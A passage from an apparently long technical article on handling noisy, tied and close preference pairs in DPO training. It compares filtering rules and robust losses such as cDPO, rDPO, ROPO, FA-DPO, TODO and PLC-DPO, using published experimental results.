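| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

This is the strongest result in favor of keeping difficult pairs, but the advantage over a random sample is only about one point. A random tenth of the data did about as well as all of it, so the benchmark leaves little room for any selection method to beat random sampling.

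The two filters may disagree because they compute margins with different models. Selective DPO uses models trained on the same dataset, so a pair they get wrong contradicts what they learned from the other half of the data. The opposite filter uses a model that was already preference-trained elsewhere, which may get a pair wrong because the subject is unfamiliar. Pairs that Selective DPO's models get wrong are therefore more likely to have a bad label, while those the other model gets wrong may be worth learning from. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the models between the two filters.

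For all four datasets, reward models trained only on the pairs with the smallest margins were also less accurate on the reasoning part of RewardBench than those trained on the full data. For Skywork, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

### Score gap and the quality of the chosen response

To test the effect of the score gap itself, Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses in each pair. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and results on AlpacaEval 2 got worse as the gap narrowed.

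Pairs with a wide gap also tend to have better chosen responses, which may explain some of the benefit attributed to the gap. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures the two effects separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the length-adjusted win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Wider gaps appeared to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses were identical. Most of the apparent benefit of a wide gap therefore came from the chosen responses.

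The small gaps in those last comparisons averaged 1.3 and 1.9 on a reward model's scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 79% and 87% of raters would prefer the chosen response at those gaps. The experiment therefore mostly compares clear pairs with very clear ones, so it doesn't show that near misses are harmless.

Pang and colleagues did test ties directly by training with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had the same score. The raw win rates were:

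| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Ties between good responses | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Ties between bad responses | 7.6% | 1.9% |

Training on ties hurt Llama and slightly helped Mistral. Whether the tied responses were good or bad made little difference. Mistral's gain is hard to explain if the labels were arbitrary, but it is small enough that much of it could be chance. For Llama, dropping the ties would have been better than training on them with DPO.

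### Imitating the chosen response

Dropping a tie also discards two answers that may be good. In MixDPO, Pang and colleagues keep one of them by changing the loss when the score gap is small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m) & \text{if } s_w - s_l \ge 0.5 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the implicit margin, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $y_{w,t}$ is its $t$-th token. The second line is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response. It doesn't include the rejected response, so it doesn't directly lower that response's probability.

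MixDPO first trains with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then by imitation on the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. Almost all of these pairs are exact ties, so MixDPO is mainly a method for handling ties, and its results provide little evidence about small but real differences.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
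| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

MixDPO was the best of the three on AlpacaEval 2, but it lowered Llama's score on Arena-Hard by almost four points. It also sorts the pairs from wide gaps to narrow ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. A separate comparison isolates it by starting from the same first stage. Going on to imitate the chosen responses in the closest pairs gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than ending training after that stage, and lowered the raw win rate only slightly.

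Another of the team's tests supports treating ties separately. They trained on the ties with DPO and used imitation on the next-closest tenth of the data instead. Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO, so MixDPO lost its whole advantage on that measure when it imitated the wrong pairs. The team presents the result as evidence that MixDPO tolerates noisy scores, because it is still comparable to the other methods.

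Imitation also stopped helping when it covered more of the data:

| Pairs trained by imitation | Number | Length-adjusted | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Gap below 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Gap below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With the widest threshold, the raw win rate was lower than the 10.2% the model had before any preference training. Based on the counts, about 31% of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1.0, so the paper's figure of about half probably includes gaps of exactly 1.0.

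The problem is probably the quality of the answers. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama to imitate every chosen response in UltraFeedback, its length-adjusted win rate was 0.3%. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, imitating the best of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt raised a different model from 12.7% to 35.8%. That model reached 37.6% with DPO when it wrote the rejected responses itself during training. Two tied responses may therefore be worth imitating if both are rated 8, but probably not if both are rated 4, and MixDPO does not distinguish between these cases.

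### What a filter removes besides bad labels

A filter that improves conversation can damage other skills. With Selective DPO, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.4% for ordinary DPO, and the other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Gao, Li and colleagues say Mistral's score fell because math problems are often among the hard pairs and because the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

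Filtering may also make a model less truthful. Pang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning as evidence that removing difficult pairs can hurt performance on "truthworthy" tasks, which could mean truthful or trustworthy. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, provides more direct evidence. Compared with ordinary DPO, Selective DPO lowered scores by 1.2 points for Mistral, 2.1 for Llama and 2.3 for Gemma, but raised Qwen's by 2.9. When trained on 60% of the pairs, Mistral scored 4.1 points higher than with ordinary DPO. The risk depends on the model and on how much data the filter removes.

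A milder rule drops only the pairs whose rejected response gets the higher reward score. It removes suspected label flips but keeps close pairs in which the chosen response scores slightly higher. Djuhera and colleagues tried it on five datasets with two models, and the average over 14 benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten cases.

Their larger recipe shows why the mix of tasks needs checking. They combined the five datasets and filtered them by reward score and prompt quality. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the filtered data, compared with 48.6% of the best original dataset, and both models got slightly worse at following instructions. Adding back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning ones, raised instruction-following above the level reached with the best original dataset.

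Large developers offer little guidance on which pairs to discard. Djuhera and colleagues note that most don't disclose the preference pairs behind their leading models, and the published rules mainly concern reward models. Under those rules, NVIDIA dropped ties, while Cohere kept carefully checked ones. A rule that works for a reward model may not work for DPO, which directly changes the probability of each answer.

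### Choosing a treatment for each pair

In the example audit of 200 close pairs, reversing every label would correct 16 and break 124. Dropping all the pairs would remove the 16 wrong labels but also lose the 124 correct ones. Treating each case separately makes more sense. An AI judge can be used for the unaudited pairs if its verdicts match the auditors' well enough.

| Verdict | When training with DPO | When training a reward model |
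|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flip | Swap the labels if the better response is acceptable; otherwise drop the pair | Swap the labels |
| Tie, both good | Replace the rejected response with a clearly worse one; if there is none, imitate a good response or drop the pair | Keep it as a tie if the loss allows ties; otherwise drop it |
| Tie, both bad | Get a better response to use as the chosen one; otherwise drop the pair | Keep it as a tie if the loss allows ties; otherwise drop it |
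| Diverging preferences | Decide what the model should do and relabel to match; otherwise drop the pair | Keep every rater's answer |
| Real but small difference | Keep it if raters confirm the label and the difference is worth teaching | Keep it, with the strength of the preference |

When both answers in a pair are good, the first choice is to replace the rejected one with a worse answer. This keeps a good chosen response and gives DPO a real difference to learn from. If no worse answer is available, a developer can train the model to imitate either one. MixDPO's results suggest limiting imitation to a small share of the data.

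When both responses in a pair are bad, the developer gains most by finding a better one. If both responses to 17 × 6 are wrong, the developer can use a correct answer as the chosen response and either wrong one as the rejected response. Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that better answers didn't help on the hardest prompts, so the developer should first try adding better answers to a sample of pairs.

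A close pair is worth keeping when the developer wants the model to learn the small difference between the responses. Suppose both answers to 17 × 6 are correct, but only the chosen one shows its working. The pair is useful for training a math tutor. For an assistant that should answer briefly, the pair would train the model against a good response, so the developer should treat it as a tie.

Before applying these rules to the whole dataset, the developer should train one model on the original pairs and one on the treated pairs, with the same number of training steps and the learning rate tuned separately for each. The two models should be compared on length-adjusted win rates, math and truthfulness. A third model, trained on a random sample the same size as the treated set, would show whether any improvement comes from choosing the right pairs or from using fewer of them.

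## Choosing a training loss that allows for ties and wrong labels

Dropping, relabeling or replacing a pair requires someone to judge it first, and nobody can judge every pair in a large dataset. A different loss can limit the damage from ties and wrong labels without a judgment on each pair. Ordinary DPO pushes the implicit margin $m$ toward the chosen response with a gradient of size $\sigma(-m)$, which never reaches zero. The alternative losses change this gradient, and each relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong.

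### One noise rate for every pair

The simplest assumption is that a known share $e$ of the labels are flips, spread at random. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, mixes in some of the opposite label, a technique known as label smoothing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when the margin $m$ equals $\log((1-e)/e)$, which is about 1.39 when $e$ is 0.2. At that setting, a single vote counts as an 80/20 split, and training lowers the margin if it rises above 1.39.

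Robust DPO (rDPO), from 2024, subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) + e\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, the loss gives the labeled direction a weight of 1.33 and the reverse direction a weight of −0.33, so the flipped labels cancel on average. If 80% of labels are right, the correct direction gets a total weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and the wrong direction gets 0, as with clean data.

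Suppose many raters label a pair with a true score gap of 2, and 20% of their labels then flip. DPO settles at a margin of 0.99 and rDPO at the correct 2.0. cDPO settles at 0.56, because the flips have already moved the labels closer to an even split and its label smoothing moves them closer still.

Most pairs have only one label, though, so nothing cancels within a pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting forces as $\sigma(-m) - e$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-m) + e/(1-2e)$ for rDPO. At $e = 0.2$, rDPO's force never falls below 0.33, so it widens the margin between two tied responses faster than DPO does.

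Both losses also need a value for $e$. Liang and colleagues show that random label flips leave rDPO's optimum unchanged only if $e$ equals the true noise rate. They leave cDPO's optimum unchanged only at $e = 0.5$, where the best margin is 0 and the model learns nothing.

### Why a single rate fails on close pairs

Real errors gather in close pairs, where one rate for the whole dataset fits badly. The table compares cDPO's target with the margin that the true scores support:

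| True score gap | Chance that a label contradicts the scores | Margin the scores support | cDPO target at $e = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 5 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.1 | 1.39 |

cDPO softens the clear pairs too much and the close pair far too little. A separate $e$ for each pair would fix this. If $e$ is the chance in the second column, the target equals the true gap in every row. A developer with several votes per pair can use the minority's share instead, so a 2–1 split gives $e = 1/3$.

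rDPO has a similar problem. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that flips shift DPO's margin by an amount that depends on each pair's own flip rate. Take two pairs with a true gap of 2 and flip rates of 5% and 35%, which average 20%. With many labels, DPO settles at 1.68 on the first pair and 0.47 on the second. Setting $e$ to 0.2 in rDPO overcorrects the first so much that it has no finite optimum, while the second reaches only 0.80.

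Qu, Li and Yuan train a small network to weight each pair. The network learns, without clean labels, to keep the model's preference stable when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. They report the largest gains at medium and high noise rates, but their experiments flip labels at random, so they don't test noise rates that vary within a dataset.

### Giving the margin a fixed target

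Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, makes no assumption about the noise rate. It limits how far a label can move the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The constant $\tau$ controls the size of the target. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so training stops once the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown to about 148 times its starting value. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ is still increasing this ratio when it reaches 500 million times its starting value. If the data include every vote, an 80/20 split lowers IPO's target to 3 and an even split lowers it to 0. But with single labels, the running pair and the Lovato pair both get a target of 5.

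IPO limits the damage from a bad label but performs somewhat worse than DPO in ordinary use. In *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), IPO's length-adjusted win rates were 3.8 to 7.8 points below DPO's across four models trained without deliberately added noise. Some gaps like this come from poor settings. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences and scored it out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. IPO scored 5.48 with default settings and 7.11 after they tuned its regularization constant, compared with 7.18 for tuned DPO.

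### Downweighting pairs that the model disputes

ROPO partly reverses DPO's emphasis on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. It does so by adding a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The second term levels off when the margin is very negative, so a label that strongly conflicts with the model's scores has less influence. Liang and colleagues use $\alpha = 14$ in their main experiments.

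Dr. DPO, another 2024 method, changes how the losses on different pairs combine:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

At $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the label. The forces below are for three pairs with margins of −2, 0 and 2. Those for Dr. DPO are calculated with the three pairs as one batch.

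| Loss | Force at −2 | Force at 0 | Force at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO, $e = 0.2$ | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO, $e = 0.2$ | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Changing the learning rate would rescale a whole row, so the pattern within each row matters more than the size of the values. ROPO and Dr. DPO both push hardest near a margin of 0, where every pair starts and where tied pairs should stay. They can protect a model from confident mistakes but offer little protection from arbitrary labels on ties.

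ROPO's second term also has an extreme optimum. Liang and colleagues prove that, at this optimum, the model's preference for the majority's choice is certain, so a 52.5% preference among raters becomes 100%. They present this as tolerance to noise, because flipped labels don't change which response has the majority. They keep some of the DPO term partly because it gives softer preferences.

Downweighting also fails when the errors are easy to learn. Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels according to length, so that the data favored shorter responses. Once they had flipped 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO predicted preferences less accurately than DPO. A model can quickly learn to prefer short responses, and the loss then downweights the correct labels instead of the flipped ones.

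The GAPO method nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall furthest. It held up better under this kind of noise but takes about twice as long per step as a simpler loss. Its weights only weakly separate correct labels from wrong ones. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth.

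### Which losses survive planted flips

Liang and colleagues compared several losses on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, with 20% or 40% of labels flipped at random. Each noise level therefore has six comparisons with DPO:

| Loss | Beats DPO with 20% flips | Beats DPO with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| rDPO | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| IPO | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| ROPO | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

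ROPO also had advantages besides its loss. It drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and samples new responses to their prompts. It then pairs a new response with one of the originals and labels the new one as rejected without comparing their quality, which can create new false negatives. On one model and dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped, the loss alone raised DPO's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the loss adds twice as many points. When no labels were deliberately flipped, the loss alone lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%.

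The results for cDPO conflict. Devanathan and colleagues found that it scored below DPO at every flip rate they tested, from 5% to 75%. On human preferences with 25% of labels flipped, DPO scored 6.73 on MT-Bench and cDPO scored 6.28. But the flips barely affected DPO. Even with 75% of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences flipped, DPO scored 6.98, above the model's 6.75 before preference training. The experiment therefore can't show how well cDPO protects against harm from wrong labels, although it does show that label smoothing can make a model worse.

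Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped, cDPO's win rate was 1.9 to 9.7 points higher than DPO's. The studies used different models, data and kinds of noise, so developers need to compare cDPO directly with DPO on their own data.

### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

FA-DPO, the method in Xu and colleagues, replaces the global rate with an estimate $\varepsilon$ for each pair:

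$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. At a margin of 0, the force is 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0, 0.3 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and 0 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the force is −0.3, so training moves the model toward the rejected response.

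FA-DPO ignores a tie only if its regression estimates a flip probability near 0.5. If the estimate for a close pair is 0.2, the loss keeps widening the margin between the two responses, however large it already is, because FA-DPO's loss on a single label has no minimum at a finite margin, unlike cDPO's.

With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained with FA-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with its starting model, compared with 56.1% for DPO. The test favored FA-DPO in two ways. Xu and colleagues first removed every pair with a score gap of 0.5 or less, which cut the training data from 61,100 pairs to 42,400 and removed nearly all the close pairs. They then flipped every pair that a simulated rater had at least a 0.8 probability of mislabeling, so the errors followed a rule that a regression could largely recover. In their test on the 1-billion-parameter model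 without added flips, FA-DPO and DPO had almost the same win rate, 66.9% and 67.0%.

### Ties as a third outcome

A developer who has recorded ties can add them to the preference model. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model by requiring a score gap to clear a threshold $\alpha$ before one side wins:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

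Here $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's 1970 version gives ties their own weight $\nu$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.65$, both models predict 24% ties between equal responses but differ when the gap widens:

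| Score gap and model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, both models | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2, Rao–Kupper | 82% | 11% | 8% |
| 2, Davidson | 73% | 17% | 10% |

Davidson's model keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B among the raters who pick a winner, whereas Rao and Kupper's changes them.

TODO, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, puts the Rao–Kupper model into DPO. Clear pairs get the loss $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$ and tied pairs get

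$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\log\frac{e^{2\alpha}-1}{(1+e^{m+\alpha})(1+e^{-m+\alpha})}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss leaves a tied pair's margin alone when it is 0 and pulls it back toward 0 with a strength of 0.74 when it is 2. For clear pairs, it pushes the margin up more strongly than DPO does, with a strength of 0.62 instead of 0.50 at a margin of 0. A tie mislabeled as a clear preference therefore does more damage than it would under DPO, so the tie labels need to be fairly complete.

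A developer can use an audit to measure the share $t$ of truly equal pairs that raters call ties, then set $\alpha = \log((1+t)/(1-t))$. If raters call half of these pairs ties, $\alpha$ should be 1.1 rather than the 0.5 used in TODO.

Guo and colleagues trained models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. With 20% ties, Mistral-7B correctly predicted 76.4% of held-out preferences when trained with TODO and 75.0% when trained with DPO. With 1,500 test pairs, chance could explain that difference. TODO's largest gain on six general benchmarks, from an average of 66.2 to 71.0, came when the training data had no ties. Its treatment of ties can't explain that gain, though its threshold for clear pairs might. Guo and colleagues suggest that Davidson's model could work too but don't test it.

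A later method also separates good ties from bad ones, which TODO does not. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, combine three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPL}} = -\big[a\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + c\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) + d\log(1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))\big]$$

The terms train the model to imitate the chosen response, compare the two responses, and lower the rejected one's probability. $r_w$ and $r_l$ are scores based on the model's own probabilities. If GPT-4 rates both UltraFeedback responses equally and at least 7 out of 10, the weights are $a = 1$ and $c = d = 0$, so the "INFUSE" pair only trains the model to imitate, much as in MixDPO. For equal ratings below 4, only $d$ is above zero, so the loss lowers the probability of the rejected response but not of the equally bad one labeled "chosen". Nath and colleagues report better results than KTO and two other methods, but the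 comparison doesn't separate the effect of handling ties from that of other differences between the methods.

### How PLC-DPO sorts pairs during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun try to handle flips and ties without extra labels. Their PLC-DPO decides during training how far to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the run.
2. Compute each pair's implicit margin and standardize it. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation to get $z$.
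3. Convert $z$ into three weights that add up to 1:

$$q_{\mathrm{clean}} \propto w_c\,e^{z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{flip}} \propto w_f\,e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{tie}} \propto w_t\,e^{-|z|/1.15}$$

4. Combine three losses with these weights, without letting gradients change the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PLC}} = -q_{\mathrm{clean}}\log\sigma(m) - q_{\mathrm{flip}}\log\sigma(-m) + q_{\mathrm{tie}}\log(1+e^{|m|})$$

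5. Blend the result with DPO according to how decisive the weights are:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PLC}}, \qquad \lambda = \gamma\Big(\frac{\max q - 1/3}{2/3}\Big)^{0.8}$$

The constants $w_c$, $w_f$ and $w_t$ are starting weights, and $\gamma$ rises to 0.85 after the warm-up. The first loss reinforces the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin toward 0.

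Suppose recent margins average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper doesn't list its starting weights, so this example uses equal ones:

| Margin | $z$ | Clean | Flip | Tie | DPO force | PLC-DPO force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 98% | under 1% | 2% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.2 | −1.5 | under 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.55 | −0.26 |

PLC-DPO reverses the label in the last row. In the middle row, where the evidence is weakest, the blend reverts to plain DPO, which pushes the responses apart. Cho, Ahn and Yun consider this a safe fallback. That is reasonable for a correct label, but if the responses are tied, the method should prevent this push.

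Subtracting the average margin can also turn mild agreement into apparent disagreement. In this example, the model slightly favors the chosen response, with a margin of 0.1, yet $z$ is −0.75 and the flip weight is 83%. Starting weights that favor the clean case would lower the flip weight.

### Win rates and the cases PLC-DPO loses

Across the 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark that Cho, Ahn and Yun report, PLC-DPO's mean win rate against DPO was 60.5%. The next best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. This rDPO may not be the debiased loss described above, because in their list of baselines they cite work on length-regularized DPO for it, which is a different method with a similar name.

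| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 45.4% | 59.6% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 39.0% |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 34.6% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | 48.1% | 48.9% |

PLC-DPO lost to DPO in eight combinations, all using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Four used Nectar and four used ORPO-mix. Its worst result was 41.2% on MT-Bench, where the margin of error is about 11 points because there are only 80 prompts.

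The largest gains are hard to attribute to label correction. HH-Golden replaces the chosen replies in HH-RLHF with better ones, so it should have few flips or ties. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained with ordinary DPO ordered 98.9% of the HH-Golden test pairs correctly. Without HH-Golden, PLC-DPO's average falls to 55.6%.

A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.75% of the time and ROPO beat DPO 56.5% of the time, so the two methods perform similarly on UltraFeedback.

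PLC-DPO helps more when many labels have been flipped at random. It averaged 50.0% against DPO over three benchmarks when both were trained on Nectar's original labels, and 72.3% when both were trained after Cho, Ahn and Yun flipped 30% of the labels. ROPO's average against DPO rose from 25.9% to 69.3%. Part of each rise comes from DPO getting worse when trained on the flipped labels.

Another test replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties. As the share of ties grew, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, with a small dip at 10% ties. The win rate of RE-PO, which estimates only whether a label is right or reversed, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. The tie loss probably explains little of PLC-DPO's lead. In a separate test on a smaller model without planted ties, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip loss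 lowered it to 51.6%.

The weights barely distinguish ties from other pairs. Cho, Ahn and Yun scored MultiPref's 10,461 pairs without training on them. The average tie weight was 0.081 when raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. It rises as it should, but even in the last group about 90% of the weight goes to the other two cases. On planted ties, the flip weight was a better indicator than the tie weight. It ranked a random tie above a random ordinary pair 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the tie weight and 50% for guessing.

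### When a model corrects its own labels

PLC-DPO relies on the margin of the model it is training, so an early mistake can grow. If the model learns during the warm-up that longer answers usually win, a correct label that favors a short answer gets a low margin, and PLC-DPO reverses it. Training on the reversed label lowers the margin further, which makes the original label look even more like a flip.

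Early errors didn't seem to build up in a test by Cho, Ahn and Yun that flipped 20% of labels at random. The average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, and a flipped pair outranked an unmodified one 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure almost unchanged and raised the mean win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

The PLC-DPO paper also compares the flip weights with a reward model that had no part in training. The reward model's preference differed from the label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs, and the flip weight was higher for a pair where they differed than for one where they matched 78% of the time. But most of the win rates come from the same reward model. If it favors long answers and PLC-DPO learns to favor them too, both the 78% figure and those win rates will look good.

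Flips in pairs that the paper calls hard give a more worrying result. These percentages are again the chance that a flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than an unmodified one:

| Share of labels flipped | Flipped pair ranks higher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 59% |

With up to 20% of labels flipped, the method was no better than guessing at finding the flipped pairs, and at 5% it rated ordinary pairs as more likely to be mislabeled than the flipped ones. Cho, Ahn and Yun emphasize that the total flip weight rises with the amount of noise, but a rising total doesn't mean the method reverses the right pairs. Unmodified pairs may also contain natural errors, which would lower the measured performance somewhat.

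Before relying on the corrections, a developer should have raters who can't see the labels judge about 200 of the pairs with the highest flip weights. If the raters agree with most of the original labels, PLC-DPO is reversing correct labels. The sample should include both short and long chosen responses, so that a shared preference for length shows up.

### Matching the loss to what is known

| What the developer knows | Loss to try first | What to watch for |
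|---|---|---|
| Several votes per pair, or scores that predict votes well | cDPO with a separate $e$ for each pair | Errors in the scores become errors in the targets |
| Which pairs are ties | TODO | Unmarked ties get a stronger push than under DPO |
| Flips are random, and an audit gives their rate | rDPO | It pushes single-label ties apart faster |
| Flips are random, but their rate is unknown | ROPO | It turns slight preferences into strong ones |
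| Errors follow something measurable, such as length | FA-DPO | Its published tests left out close pairs |
| Both flips and ties exist, but nobody knows where | PLC-DPO | It may reverse correct labels |
| Labels are mostly right and gaps are wide | DPO | Corrections have little to fix |

The first option suits close pairs best because its target shrinks with the score gap. None of the comparisons above includes it, so a developer should test it against ordinary DPO and against cDPO with one global rate. The developer should also tune $\beta$, or the equivalent constant, separately for each loss, since tuning alone moved IPO from well below DPO to nearly level with it.
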